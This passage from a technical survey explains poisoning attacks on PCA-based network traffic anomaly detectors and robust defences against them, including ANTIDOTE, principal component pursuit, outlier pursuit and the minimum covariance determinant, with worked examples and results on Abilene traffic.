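with φ between −90° and 90°. The other half of the circle only repeats the same axes with opposite signs. The algorithm divides this range into G equal steps, computes the scaled MAD at each of the G + 1 angles and keeps the best. With G = 8, the table above shows five of the nine angles it would try.

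**Searching all dimensions.** With 54 links, a grid over all directions at once would be far too large. The algorithm instead starts with the first link's axis as its best direction, then searches the plane between the current best direction and each link's axis in turn. Whenever it finds a direction with a larger MAD, that direction becomes the new best. After each pass through all the links, it halves the range of angles, first to ±45°, then to ±22.5°, and so on, to make finer adjustments. The best direction is soon no longer perpendicular to the link axes, so a program must rescale each candidate to unit length before comparing it. Otherwise a candidate could have a larger MAD simply because its vector was longer.

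The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of links. For example, ten passes over 54 links with 21 angles per link would take 11,340 evaluations of the MAD per component.

The algorithm finds the remaining components by deflation. After finding the first component, it projects the data onto the space perpendicular to it, which removes all variation along that component. It then searches the projected data for the next component, and repeats both steps until it has the desired number, which is four on Abilene. In the small network, removing the first component leaves only the readings of link 2.

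Nelson stresses that the search contributes nothing to robustness. The same grid search with the standard deviation in place of the MAD would approximate ordinary PCA, and on the poisoned data it would settle near 45°. Any other search that reliably found the direction of greatest MAD would be as robust as PCA-GRID. A better search improves accuracy, since a poor one may stop at a direction whose MAD is well below the maximum, which was a flaw of earlier algorithms.

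### A threshold from the median and the MAD

Robust components alone would not have protected the detector in the small network. If the operator kept the normal direction along link 1 but computed the Q-statistic from the ordinary variance of the residuals, the planted values of 60 and 100 would raise that variance to 1,115 and δ to 112. The fully poisoned detector had a lower δ, 61.3, because its turned component absorbed some of the chaff.

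On the Abilene data, Nelson found an error in the opposite direction. The Q-statistic gave a reasonable threshold with ordinary PCA, but with PCA-GRID it vastly underestimated the spread of the residuals, so the detector would have raised alarms on too much normal traffic. The formula requires normally distributed residuals, and these had a longer tail of large values.

The problem was worse for PCA-GRID partly because the two methods treat unusual slices differently. Ordinary PCA chooses the subspace that minimises the sum of squared residuals, so extreme slices pull the subspace towards them, which shortens the tail of the residuals. PCA-GRID largely ignores those slices when it picks its directions, so their full size remains in the residuals. The variances used in the formula may add to the error. In the manual of the R package pcaPP, which includes the grid algorithm, Fritz and Filzmoser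 list the maximised robust spread as each component's standard deviation. A Q-statistic computed from such values describes the middle of the data and assumes a tail as thin as a normal distribution's.

ANTIDOTE therefore fits a different distribution to the squared residuals. The Laplace distribution has a centre c and a scale b, and its density falls off exponentially on both sides of c, more slowly than the normal distribution's. The probability of a value more than t above the centre is ½e^(−t/b). Setting this equal to the acceptable false alarm rate β gives t = b ln(1/(2β)), so the threshold is

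δ² = c + b ln(1/(2β)).

The centre c can be estimated by the median of the squared residuals. For the scale, note that a Laplace variable lies within m of its centre with probability 1 − e^(−m/b). The MAD is the value of m for which this is one half, so MAD = b ln 2, or b = MAD/ln 2. (Nelson's formula for b has an additional √2, which gives the same result if his standard Laplace distribution has a variance of 1.) Substituting both estimates gives

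δ² = median + MAD × log₂(1/(2β)).

Halving the acceptable false alarm rate thus raises the threshold by exactly one MAD. At a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is about 9.0 MADs above the median, whereas a normal distribution with the same median and MAD would put it only 4.6 above. The long tail makes the threshold suitable for PCA-GRID's residuals. The threshold resists poison because it is based on the median and the MAD, so one from a normal distribution fitted with the same two estimates would be just as resistant.

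Nelson justifies the choice of the Laplace distribution empirically, saying that it fitted the long tail he observed and gave consistently more reliable thresholds than the Q-statistic. It can't describe squared residuals exactly, because it is symmetric and extends below zero, while squared residuals can't be negative. An operator using it on another network would need to check the false alarm rate again.

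The next table shows the results of applying both complete detectors to the small network at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Thresholds are given as distances (δ, not δ²), and the last column assumes link 1 is at its usual average.

| | Centre on link 2 | Angle of normal direction | Threshold | Smallest surge caught on link 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PCA, clean | 0 | 0° | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Ordinary PCA, poisoned | 15.2 | 45° | 61.3 | 102 |
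| Robust version, clean | 0 | 0° | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Robust version, poisoned | 3.3 | 0° | 10.1 | 13.4 |

The robust version also flags both planted slices of chaff, which have residuals of about 57 and 97 against a threshold of 10.1, and none of the nine untouched slices. With ordinary PCA, none of the eleven slices exceeds the poisoned threshold. If the operator deletes flagged slices before retraining, as Nelson did in his experiments with attacks that build up slowly, the robust detector would leave this chaff out of the next training set, while the ordinary one would keep it.

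## How the robust traffic detector did under poisoning

In the two-link example, the robust components kept their direction while the ordinary ones turned. But the example used eleven invented time slices, so an operator can't use it to estimate how many attacks would get through on a real network. Rubinstein and colleagues measured how many got through ANTIDOTE and the ordinary PCA detector on recorded Abilene traffic. Nelson gives the fullest account of the experiments.

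### One week for training, the next for testing

The recordings cover 24 weeks between March and September 2004. Abilene had 12 points of presence at the time, and so 12 × 12 = 144 origin-destination flows, including those that enter and leave at the same point. The detectors monitor 54 links, which are the 15 connections between points of presence, counted once in each direction, plus an entry and an exit link at each point. Each week has 2,016 five-minute windows.

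In the main experiments, the detectors were trained on week 20, which the attacker had poisoned, and tested on attacks in week 21. Rubinstein and colleagues chose these two August weeks because ordinary PCA missed the fewest attacks in them. An operator could not count on such good weeks. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, found PCA difficult to tune for practical use, and Nelson saw it perform poorly in many other unpoisoned Abilene weeks. Starting from PCA at its best is a fair way to measure the damage from chaff, but it is less informative about how the two detectors would compare in an ordinary week.

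The experimenters simulated denial-of-service attacks, which are floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim. For each attack, they replaced one flow's volume in one window with 1.2 × 10⁸, which is 1.5 times the cutoff Lakhina and colleagues had used for an anomalous volume. They did this for every flow in every window, making 290,304 attacks. Nelson concedes that using one size for all flows is a drawback. The same volume is a much larger surge on a quiet flow than on a busy one.

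False alarms were harder to count because the recorded traffic may contain unlabelled anomalies. Rubinstein and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each flow, set aside the 1% of points furthest from it, and counted alarms only in windows where all 144 flows stayed close to their curves. If the discarded points were independent across flows, only 0.99¹⁴⁴, or about 24%, of the windows would remain. The points probably cluster, so the true share is higher, but the false positive rates still describe only calm traffic. This may make ANTIDOTE's rate in particular look too low, because a robust model tends to leave rare, harmless events with large residuals, and the count excludes many of the windows where such events occur.

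### Three ways to add chaff

In each experiment the attacker poisoned a single flow, the one the later attack would use. In each window, the uninformed scheme randomly adds either a fixed amount of chaff or none. The locally informed scheme adds chaff only when the link where the chaff enters is busier than average, and adds more the busier that link is. The globally informed scheme, which assumes an attacker who knows all present and future traffic, uses Nelson's variance-maximising solution.

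Rubinstein and colleagues measure chaff as the average increase in traffic on the links that the target flow crosses. An Abilene flow crosses 4.5 links on average, so the average link carries 12 flows. If all the flows were the same size, raising a link's traffic by 10% would take chaff equal to 1.2 times the target flow's own volume. An operator who monitors only link totals would see a 10% rise, even though the target flow had more than doubled.

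### Damage to the ordinary detector

Ordinary PCA had blind spots even without chaff. Nelson measured how much the length of the residual grows when a flow gains one unit of traffic, and called this the residual rate. When the rate is near zero, a surge in the flow barely changes the residual. Over the 24 weeks, 99% of flows had a median rate above 1, but the two flows connecting Chicago and Los Angeles had consistently low rates. An attacker using either of them might not have needed any chaff. PCA-GRID did not have this weakness on those two flows, although both methods were moderately weak on traffic entering and leaving at Washington.

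Chaff made many other flows vulnerable too.

| Chaff in the training week | Scheme | Attacks missed by PCA |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.67% |
| 10% | Locally informed | 28% |
| 10% | Globally informed | 38% |
| 30% | Globally informed | about 90% |

The uninformed scheme did the least damage. At 10% chaff, the locally informed attacker was nearly three quarters as effective as the globally informed one. Nelson considers 30% chaff risky for the attacker because the operator would probably notice the extra traffic, so he used the locally informed scheme for most of the remaining tests. In an earlier version of the experiment, Rubinstein and colleagues found that adding 10% of this kind of chaff raised the false negative rate from 4% to 24%, and adding 4% doubled it. The figures differ between versions of the experiment, but the damage was large in both.

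At a 28% success rate, most attacks still fail, but Rubinstein and colleagues point out that the attacker can try again in another window. If the attempts were independent, three of them would give a 63% chance of at least one success, though the failed attempts would set off alarms. The 28% is also an average over all flows and windows, so every flow may have become somewhat easier to attack, or some may have become very easy while others stayed safe.

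Poisoning also lowered the detector's ROC curve, so resetting the threshold would not have repaired the detector. The average curve was clearly worse at 10% chaff and close to random guessing at 20%. As chaff increased, the detection rate and the false alarm rate dropped together. An operator could easily have mistaken this for an improvement, since there would have been fewer false alarms.

### ANTIDOTE against the same chaff

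At every level of locally informed chaff, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many attacks as ordinary PCA. At 10% chaff, that would put its false negative rate near 14%, still well above PCA's 3.67% with clean training data.

ANTIDOTE's advantage is clearer in the ROC curves. At 10% chaff its average curve stayed close to the ideal, so a suitable threshold could still combine a high detection rate with few false alarms. Its mean AUC was slightly below PCA's without chaff but above it at 5% chaff, and the gap widened as chaff increased. ANTIDOTE would therefore be the better choice even for an operator who expected only a little poisoning, at least on this network.

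Nelson also compared the two detectors flow by flow at 10% chaff, because an average could hide flows on which the robust detector did badly. ANTIDOTE had the higher AUC on most of the 144 flows, often by a wide margin. PCA did better only on flows where both detectors had an AUC near 1, so the difference hardly mattered.

The globally informed scheme did the most damage to PCA and the least to ANTIDOTE. Nelson attributes this to having designed the chaff to defeat PCA, without optimising it against the robust method. Chaff that maximises variance can push a few windows very far out, which has little effect on the MAD. In Nelson's plot of one such attack, with 35% chaff, some poisoned windows lie too far from the rest to fit in the frame. Ordinary PCA's first component swings towards the target flow, while PCA-GRID's turns only slightly.

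Random chaff, by contrast, was about as effective against ANTIDOTE as against PCA. It shifts roughly half of the windows by the same amount, and Nelson argues that any subspace method would then struggle to separate the original traffic from the shifted traffic. The MAD's breakdown guarantee also ends when half the data is bad. In the two-link network, 167 units of chaff in two slices left the scaled MAD of link 2 at 4.4, but adding 20 units to every second slice, 100 units in all, would double it to 8.9.

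Even so, random chaff harmed both detectors much less than informed chaff harmed PCA. Its success against ANTIDOTE matters mainly because the attacker knew nothing about the traffic and did not try to exploit the robust method.

### Poisoning over many weeks

An attacker with more time can raise the amount of chaff gradually, which Rubinstein and colleagues call a Boiling Frog attack. Before each weekly retraining, the detector deletes the windows it flagged as anomalous. The first week's training data are clean, then the attacker adds a little chaff and increases it each week, so that each new model has already been trained on slightly poisoned data when the amount of chaff goes up.

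The recorded Abilene traffic changed so much over the six months that PCA often failed from one week to the next even without an attacker, so Rubinstein and colleagues simulated traffic with no long-term trend. To model each flow, they fitted cycles with periods from 1.5 hours to a week to its traffic in week 20. They then added random noise and occasional surges, and limited each link's traffic to its real capacity. The attacker used the locally informed scheme and increased average traffic on the attacked links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week.

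| Weekly growth | Attacks missed by PCA | Attacks missed by ANTIDOTE | Chaff rejected by PCA | Chaff rejected by ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Rises every week | Below 20% after ten weeks | About 5% | About 9% |
| 2% | Over 50% after ten weeks | Below 20% after ten weeks | About 5% | About 9% |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls | About 5% | Grows to most of it |
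| 15% | Over 70% after three weeks | Peaks within a few weeks, then falls | High at first, about 5% after a month | Grows to most of it |

Weekly deletion worked against PCA and in favour of ANTIDOTE. Once PCA's model had turned a little towards the target flow, it classed more of the next week's chaff as normal. That chaff stayed in the training set and turned the model further. Even on the 15% schedule, where PCA rejected some of the chaff at first, its model was distorted enough after a month to let nearly all of it through. ANTIDOTE's model turned less, so the growing chaff stood out more each week. ANTIDOTE therefore deleted more of it and trained its next model on cleaner data.

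In *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short 2009 paper, the same team describes the Boiling Frog attack as needing much less chaff in exchange for a moderately longer campaign. The figures only partly support this. Raising PCA's false negative rate to 50% in a single week takes about 18% chaff. Three weekly increases of 5% have the same effect, but if they compound, traffic ends up about 16% above its starting level. The attacker gains mainly by avoiding a large jump in any single week. The comparison is also rough, since the 18% comes from recorded traffic and the three-week figure from simulated traffic.

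Slow poisoning schedules are the main concern with ANTIDOTE. A schedule of 15% a week doubles the traffic on the attacked links in five weeks, which an operator would probably notice without an anomaly detector. At 1% or 2% a week, ANTIDOTE rejected only about a tenth of the chaff, and its false negative rate kept rising slowly, although Nelson thinks the rate would eventually level off.

Rubinstein and colleagues defend the simulation by noting that traffic without a trend is an easy case for PCA, so a detector that fails on it is unlikely to do better on a real network. This is a good argument about PCA's failure, but it gives less support to ANTIDOTE's success, because doing well on easy data is weak evidence about harder data. On a network whose legitimate traffic also grows by 1% or 2% a week, ANTIDOTE would have to reject the chaff while accepting the growth, and the simulation did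 not test whether it could.

### Attacks designed for ANTIDOTE

None of the attackers in these experiments adapted to the robust detector. The uninformed and locally informed schemes follow fixed rules, and Nelson derived the globally informed one from the weaknesses of ordinary PCA. The halved false negative rate therefore applies to attackers who either didn't know the operator had switched to ANTIDOTE or didn't act on that knowledge. A designer who assumes the attacker knows the algorithm, as Huang and colleagues advise, should expect a smaller benefit.

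Nelson leaves open what the worst-case attack on ANTIDOTE would be and how attacker and defender would act if each anticipated the other. Because the detector uses robust estimators, he thinks it unlikely that any poisoning strategy could ruin it completely. But an attacker only needs to turn one component far enough to hide one flow, as the more evenly spread chaff did in the two-link network. Random chaff also stayed effective by moving many windows a moderate distance. An attack optimised against ANTIDOTE would probably also make many modest changes rather than a few extreme ones.

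Coordinated poisoning from several entry points has also not been tested in a realistic form. Rubinstein and colleagues gave only the globally informed attacker access to every link, and that attacker's best plan against PCA was still to put all the chaff on the target flow. The best plan might be different against a detector that largely ignores a few extreme windows.

Two later studies examine related problems, but neither reports ANTIDOTE's false negative rate against an attacker who has optimised the chaff for it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Subspace Learning* (2019) derives the changes to a data set that turn the learned subspace furthest for a given total size of change. It finds that the best strategy depends on that total and on how strongly the data vary in each direction, but it studies ordinary PCA. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022),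 by Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, covers industrial control systems, where the data and the detectors differ from those on a backbone network.

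## Splitting traffic into a low-rank part and a sparse part

PCA-GRID, the robust algorithm inside ANTIDOTE, limits how much any one time slice can shift the model. But when a single flow surges, the other flows in that time slice are usually normal. *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (Candès, Li and colleagues, 2009) proposed principal component pursuit (PCP), which works on individual cells of the traffic matrix. PCP splits the matrix into a regular pattern and a set of isolated deviations, and computes both at once.

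### Two norms and a weight

Let M be a matrix of traffic volumes with a row for each time slice and a column for each flow or link. PCP looks for

M = L + S,

where L has low rank, meaning that a few patterns over time generate all its columns, and S is sparse, meaning that most of its cells are zero. Finding the lowest rank and the fewest nonzero cells directly is computationally intractable for large matrices. Candès and colleagues instead minimise

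‖L‖\* + λ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = M.

The nuclear norm ‖L‖\* is the sum of L's singular values. Each singular value gives the size of one component, and a matrix of rank r has r nonzero singular values. ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all cells in S. The weight λ is one over the square root of the matrix's larger dimension. A week of five-minute slices gives 2,016 rows, so λ is about 0.022.

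A surge of 100 units in a single cell would, by itself, add 100 to the objective being minimized if assigned to L, but only 2.2 if assigned to S. A level of 1 unit in every cell of a 2,016 × 121 matrix would add 494 in L and 5,433 in S. The minimization therefore tends to put isolated surges in S and shared patterns in L.

### The alternating solver

The solver starts with S and a correction matrix Z both set to zero, then repeats three steps:

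1. Compute the singular values of M − S + Z, reduce each by τ, and set any negative result to zero. The matrix with these reduced singular values is the new L.
2. Move every cell of M − L + Z towards zero by λτ, and set cells smaller than λτ to zero. This is the new S.
3. Add M − L − S, the part that L and S don't yet account for, to Z.

Candès and colleagues set τ to four times the average absolute value of the cells in M. They stop when the size of M − L − S is less than a ten-millionth of the size of M.

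Suppose four flows each carry 10 units in each of four time slices, except in one cell, where a surge of 20 raises the value to 30. Here λ is 0.5, τ is 45 and λτ is 22.5. The nonzero singular values of M are 47.3 and 12.7. The first step subtracts τ from each and sets negative results to zero, which leaves 2.3 and 0, so L already has rank one. L contains 1.2 in the surge cell, which leaves 28.8 for the second step. That step subtracts λτ, so S contains 6.3 in the surge cell. All other cells of S are set to zero, because the values left in them after subtracting L are at most 9.6, which is less than λτ.

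| | S, surge cell | L, surge cell | L, rest of its row and column | L, all other cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one iteration | 6.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| After two iterations | 13.1 | 16.9 | 11.8 | 8.2 |
| Exact solution | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

PCP thus recovers the whole 30-unit surge. PCA without centring would compute the best rank-one approximation, which assigns 23.7 of those units to normal traffic and leaves a residual of 6.3.

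### When the split is correct

Some matrices have no unique split. A matrix with a single nonzero cell, for instance, is both sparse and low-rank. Candès and colleagues therefore require that L not be concentrated in a few rows or columns. They measure this with an incoherence parameter, written κ here, which is 1 when every row and column contributes equally to L's components and grows as the components concentrate. They also assume that the nonzero cells of S lie at random positions. If n₁ is the larger dimension of the matrix and n₂ the smaller, PCP then recovers L and S exactly, with very high probability, as long as

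rank(L) ≤ ρᵣn₂ / (κ(log n₁)²) and S has at most ρₛn₁n₂ nonzero cells,

where ρᵣ and ρₛ are constants.

The theorem allows deviations of any size, which is useful against an attacker who sends large surges. But its limit on rank is strict. For a 2,016 × 121 matrix with ρᵣ and κ both set to 1, the rank can be at most about 2, while real traffic matrices seem to need about 10. PCP often works outside the theorem's conditions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

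The assumption that corrupted cells fall in random positions is a bigger problem for security, because an attacker chooses where to put chaff. Candès and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Chandrasekaran and others that does not assume random positions. For a square matrix with 2,016 rows and a single, perfectly spread component, the earlier theorem allows at most three corrupted cells in any column.

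### Corrupted time slices

An attacker may also corrupt every cell of a time slice. Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, point out that cell-by-cell methods fail in this case. Their alternative, outlier pursuit, replaces S with a matrix C in which whole observations are either zero or nonzero. With time slices as rows, it minimises

‖L‖\* + λ(‖c₁‖ + ‖c₂‖ + …), subject to L + C = M,

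where ‖cᵢ‖ is the length of row i of C, the square root of its sum of squares. If L has rank r, outlier pursuit finds the correct subspace and identifies the corrupt slices outside it whenever the contamination fraction satisfies

ε/(1 − ε) ≤ 9/(121κr).

With four components and κ = 1, this allows ε up to 1.8%, or 36 slices in a week. Xu and colleagues also show that no algorithm can guarantee success once ε reaches 1/(r + 1), which is 20% for four components. Suppose the clean slices form four equal groups, each along its own direction, and the attacker adds a fifth group of the same size along another direction. No algorithm can then tell from the data which four groups are genuine.

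*Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2016) gives the exact number of rows an adversary must add to a clean matrix to stop a defender from reliably recovering its subspace. The 2017 version, *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning*, assumes the adversary knows the clean data, the training algorithm and its settings. Suppose the clean matrix has n rows, rank k and no noise, and let m be the largest number of its rows that fit in a subspace of k − 1 dimensions. If the adversary adds fewer than n − m rows, the defender can always recover the true subspace. If the adversary can add n − m or more, some choice of rows prevents any algorithm from succeeding more than half the time.

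The component that the fewest clean rows depend on is therefore the most vulnerable. With four equal groups, n − m is a quarter of n, which again gives ε = 20%. But if one component of a week's traffic appears in only 200 of the 2,016 slices, 200 added rows are enough, and ε is 9%. If any k clean rows determine the subspace, the adversary needs almost as many rows as there are clean ones.

The proof of recovery relies on a search for n rows that together have rank k. With 200 poisoned rows among 2,216, there are more than 10²⁸⁰ subsets to check, so the theorem shows that recovery is possible, but the search is impractical. Liu and colleagues also give a faster implementation. When the data are noisy, recovery requires the true subspace to fit the clean data better than any wrong subspace fits the n − n₁ clean rows it fits best, where n₁ is the number of added rows. This condition is hard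 to meet because a subspace tilted very slightly from the true one fits noisy data almost as well.

Their final result bounds the prediction error of a linear regression fitted in the recovered subspace. The method discards the rows with the largest errors, which limits the influence of extreme added rows. But the regression needs a known response for each row, which an anomaly detector usually lacks. The theorems also cover only added rows, whereas chaff on a backbone can slightly alter every existing row.

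### The sparse part as the alarm

ANTIDOTE learns a model from one week and applies it to the next. With PCP, an operator can instead train and detect in one calculation on the current week, treating each nonzero cell in S as an alarm that identifies the flow and the time. If the operator analyses each week separately, chaff sent last week has no effect on this week's result, so the attacker has to place the chaff in the same matrix as the attack.

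PCP ignores the order of the time slices, so shuffling the rows would not change which cells it flags. *Internet Traffic Matrix Structural Analysis Based on Multi-Resolution RPCA* (2015) combines robust PCA with multi-resolution analysis to use that order.

In *Structural Analysis of Network Traffic Matrix via Relaxed Principal Component Pursuit* (2011), Wang, Hu and colleagues applied a version of PCP to eight weeks of Abilene traffic and four weeks from GEANT, a European research network. They first tried to sort the ordinary principal components into daily cycles, spikes and noise. In seven of the twelve weeks, components that fitted none of these classes, or more than one, accounted for over 70% of the traffic's energy (its sum of squares). In the first Abilene week, each of the four largest components mixed a daily cycle with short spikes. Large anomalies had distorted the components,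 much as routing outages can.

Real traffic fluctuates a little in every cell, so Wang and colleagues added a third matrix for noise. They estimated each flow's noise from the MAD of its fastest fluctuations.

| | Abilene | GEANT |
|---|---|---|
| Time slices per week | 2,016 | 672 |
| Flows used | 121 | 457–483 |
| Rank of L | 10–13 | 28–31 |
| Nonzero cells in S | 13–16% | 9–10% |
| Computing time | 24–168 seconds | 312–489 seconds |

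Wang and colleagues take the low ranks and sparse matrices as support for their model. The evidence is weak because the method penalises high rank and nonzero cells, so it tends to produce such matrices from any data. An operator also can't treat every nonzero cell as an alarm. The first Abilene week has 32,766 of them, about 16 per time slice, so a practical detector needs a further threshold on S.

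Mardani, Mateos and Giannakis (2012), in *Recovery of Low-Rank Plus Compressed Sparse Matrices*, adapted PCP for operators who have only link totals by using the routing matrix, here called R. They arrange time slices as columns and write

Y = X + RA,

where Y contains the link totals, X the normal link traffic and A the anomalies in individual flows. Minimising ‖X‖\* + λ‖A‖₁ then gives alarms for flows even though the operator never measured them.

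On a simulated network with 106 links and 380 flows, this method caught 97% of anomalies at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Anomalies occupied about 0.1% of the cells, so around 91% of the alarms would be genuine. In a separate test with random matrices, accuracy depended strongly on the ratio of links to flows. The relative error in A was below 0.01% with half as many links as flows, 8% with a third as many, and 63% with a fifth as many. Abilene has 54 links and 144 flows, so its ratio lies between one half and one third.

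Mardani and colleagues also used three weeks of traffic from Internet2, the successor to Abilene. They didn't know which traffic was anomalous, so they estimated this by running ordinary PCP on the flow data. Their test on real traffic therefore measures how well the link-based method agrees with PCP, and can't detect mistakes that the two methods share.

In *Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks*, Paffenroth, Kay and Servi (2018) returned to training and detecting in separate steps. They described 8,322 packets from a DARPA intrusion data set by 94 features, such as addresses, ports and packet length. They applied PCP to packets recorded before the first attack, then measured how far later packets lay from the subspace of L. A packet set off an alarm if any of its features deviated by more than a threshold.

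Ordinary PCA missed most of the attack packets. PCP with the standard λ of 0.011 caught more but raised many false alarms, because it left too few dimensions for normal traffic. Paffenroth and colleagues then chose λ = 0.157 using two attack stages, a scan of addresses and a search for a vulnerable service. On a third stage, in which the attacker exploited the service, PCP with this value had a better ROC curve than either PCA or PCP with the standard λ.

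Tuning λ in this way requires labelled attacks and may reduce protection against poisoning. A larger λ penalizes cells in S more heavily, and the method approaches ordinary PCA as λ grows. Paffenroth and colleagues trained on data from before the attacks and didn't test poisoned training data, so their experiment could not have revealed any loss of protection.

### A week of chaff along one flow

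Chaff sent along one flow all week fills the same few columns of the traffic matrix, so it can have low rank. Candès and colleagues note that when errors are confined to a few columns, it may be impossible for any method to separate L from S. In their airport video, PCP put moving pedestrians in S but left in L a person who stood still throughout. Mardani and colleagues also warn that the split is ambiguous when a sparse change matches patterns already present in normal traffic. These findings suggest that PCP may class persistent chaff as normal, though the argument is mathematical, not experimental.

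Suppose an idealised network has 121 flows of equal size that all follow the same daily cycle, between half and one and a half times their average volume. The attacker adds chaff to one flow in proportion to that cycle. Every column still follows the same pattern, so M has rank one. The optimality condition that Candès and colleagues derive then implies that PCP assigns all the chaff to L, even if the chaff raises the flow to ten times its normal volume.

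Hiding the chaff doesn't necessarily hide the attack. If the attacker then floods the same flow for a single time slice, by the same condition PCP still puts the whole flood in S, because absorbing an isolated surge into L would raise PCP's objective far more than leaving it in S. The attacker would do better to spread the flood over the week and make it follow the daily cycle, as the chaff does.

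A detector that learns L first and measures later traffic against its subspace, like the one in the DARPA test, would be more vulnerable to poisoning. In the idealised network, 99% of a surge in the target flow remains in that flow's residual without chaff, but only 55% remains after the tenfold chaff, because the chaff has turned the subspace towards the target flow.

Random chaff is easier to hide in link totals than in flow measurements. Suppose the attacker adds the same amount to q links in k of 2,016 time slices. If we ignore the ordinary traffic, this chaff adds a smaller penalty in the low-rank part L than in the sparse part S when kq exceeds 2,016. For a flow that crosses five links, that means chaff in just over a fifth of the slices, and the random scheme tested against ANTIDOTE added it in about half. In a matrix of flows, the same chaff occupies only one column, so its penalty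 is never smaller in L unless it matches a pattern in the ordinary traffic.

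## Robust covariance in detectors that use Mahalanobis distance

A detector based on Mahalanobis distance measures how far a record deviates in every direction, in units of the data's usual spread in that direction, whereas a PCA detector measures only the residual and ignores how far the record lies along the normal directions. To train a Mahalanobis detector, an operator has to estimate a centre and a covariance matrix, and poisoned data can distort both.

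### The distance and its cutoff

For a record x with p features, the Mahalanobis distance is

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ is the centre and Σ the covariance matrix. With one feature, d is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean. With several, it also reflects correlation. If traffic on two links normally rises and falls together, a record with one link busy and the other quiet has a large distance even when each volume is ordinary by itself.

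If clean records are normally distributed, their squared Mahalanobis distances follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. The usual cutoff for the distance is the square root of that distribution's 97.5% quantile, which is 2.72 for two features and 8.73 for 54. This cutoff is meant to flag 2.5% of clean records, or about 50 of the 2,016 five-minute windows in a week. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017) report in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* that the true rate is often higher when the centre and covariance are estimated robustly. For small data sets, they recommend an F-distribution as a better approximation.

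### Masking in two dimensions

Suppose clean records have two uncorrelated features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and an attacker places 20% of the training data at (10, 0). The mean moves to (2, 0). The variance along the first axis becomes 16.8, of which 0.8 comes from the spread of the clean records and 0.2 × 0.8 × 10² = 16 from the gap between the two groups. The poison's Mahalanobis distance is then 8/√16.8 = 1.95, below the cutoff of 2.72, whereas it would be 10 with the clean mean and covariance. The poisoned detector would also miss any later attack on that axis up to (13.1, 0).

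Poison placed further out would still escape detection. If a share ε of the data sits at one point, that point's squared Mahalanobis distance, computed with the ordinary mean and covariance, never exceeds (1 − ε)/ε. At a 20% share, the distance therefore never exceeds 2, wherever the attacker puts the poison. The detection cutoff rises with the number of features but this bound does not, so masking takes less poison in higher dimensions. With two features, an attacker needs to place about 12% of the data at one point to avoid detection at any distance. With 54 features, 1.3% is enough.

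Masking also happens without an attacker. Hubert and colleagues examined 59 Italian wines described by 13 chemical measurements. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances flagged none of them, while robust distances clearly separated seven from the rest.

### The most compact subset

Their robust distances use the minimum covariance determinant (MCD). The operator chooses a number h between half the records and all of them. The MCD is the mean and covariance of the h records whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. *Real-time outlier detection for large datasets by RT-DetMCD* (2019) explains that the determinant corresponds to the volume of the ellipsoid around the records, so the chosen subset is the most concentrated.

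A compact subset understates the spread of the full data, so the raw MCD scales the subset's covariance up by a constant to the right size for normally distributed data. According to *RobPy* (2024), a reweighting step almost always follows in practice. This step recomputes the mean and covariance from every record within the 97.5% cutoff of the raw estimate, not just the h most central. The table gives the results for a large sample, with h equal to half the data.

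| | Centre | Variance, first axis | Variance, second axis | Distance of (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Ordinary estimate, poisoned | (2, 0) | 16.8 | 0.8 | 1.95 |
| Raw MCD, poisoned | (0, 0) | 1.34 | 1.34 | 8.6 |
| Reweighted MCD, poisoned | (0, 0) | 1.07 | 1.07 | 9.7 |

The choice of h sets the breakdown point. For n records, Hubert and colleagues give it as

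min(n − h + 1, h − k)/n,

where k is the largest number of records that lie in one hyperplane (a line in two dimensions). With n − h + 1 bad records, every subset of size h contains at least one, and the estimate can grow without limit. With h − k, the attacker can fill up a hyperplane until it holds h records, and the determinant drops to zero. For 2,016 windows of traffic on 54 links, the best choice is h = 1,035, which gives a breakdown point of 48.7% if no hyperplane holds more than 54 windows. Many operators prefer an h of 75%, which lowers the breakdown point to 25% but makes better use of clean data.

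Repeated values can make k very large. In intrusion data, a feature such as the number of failed logins is zero in nearly every record. If 60% of the records have a zero for the same feature, they all lie in one hyperplane. An MCD with h near one half would then pick its subset from those records and return a determinant of zero even without an attack. With h at 75%, an attacker would need only 15% of the records to make the determinant zero.

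A high breakdown point also doesn't guarantee that the MCD leaves the poison out. Suppose the attacker moves the poisoned 20% of the data from (10, 0) to (3, 0), still beyond the cutoff for clean data. The most compact half containing only clean records has a covariance determinant of 0.17. A half containing the poison and the clean records nearest the first axis has a determinant of 0.13, because the poisoned points are identical and take up no volume. The MCD therefore includes the poison, and a later attack at (3, 0) raises no alarm. A Boiling Frog attack can also shift the centre gradually over several rounds of retraining.

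### FAST-MCD and the concentration step

Computing the MCD exactly means comparing all subsets of size h. With 100 records and h = 75 there are already about 2.4 × 10²³ of them. Rousseeuw and Van Driessen published a practical approximation, FAST-MCD, in 1999. It works as follows:

1. Draw p + 1 records at random and compute their mean and covariance. If the determinant is zero, add records until it isn't.
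2. Compute the distance of every record from this estimate and keep the h closest.
3. Apply the concentration step twice: compute the mean and covariance of the current h records, measure all distances again, and keep the h closest.
4. Repeat from many random draws, and keep the ten subsets with the lowest determinants.
5. Continue the concentration step on those ten until the determinant stops falling, then take the lowest.

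The algorithm starts from p + 1 records because a small draw is more likely to be clean. If 20 of 100 records are poisoned, three random records are all clean about half the time. The chance that 50 random records are all clean is about one in 11 million.

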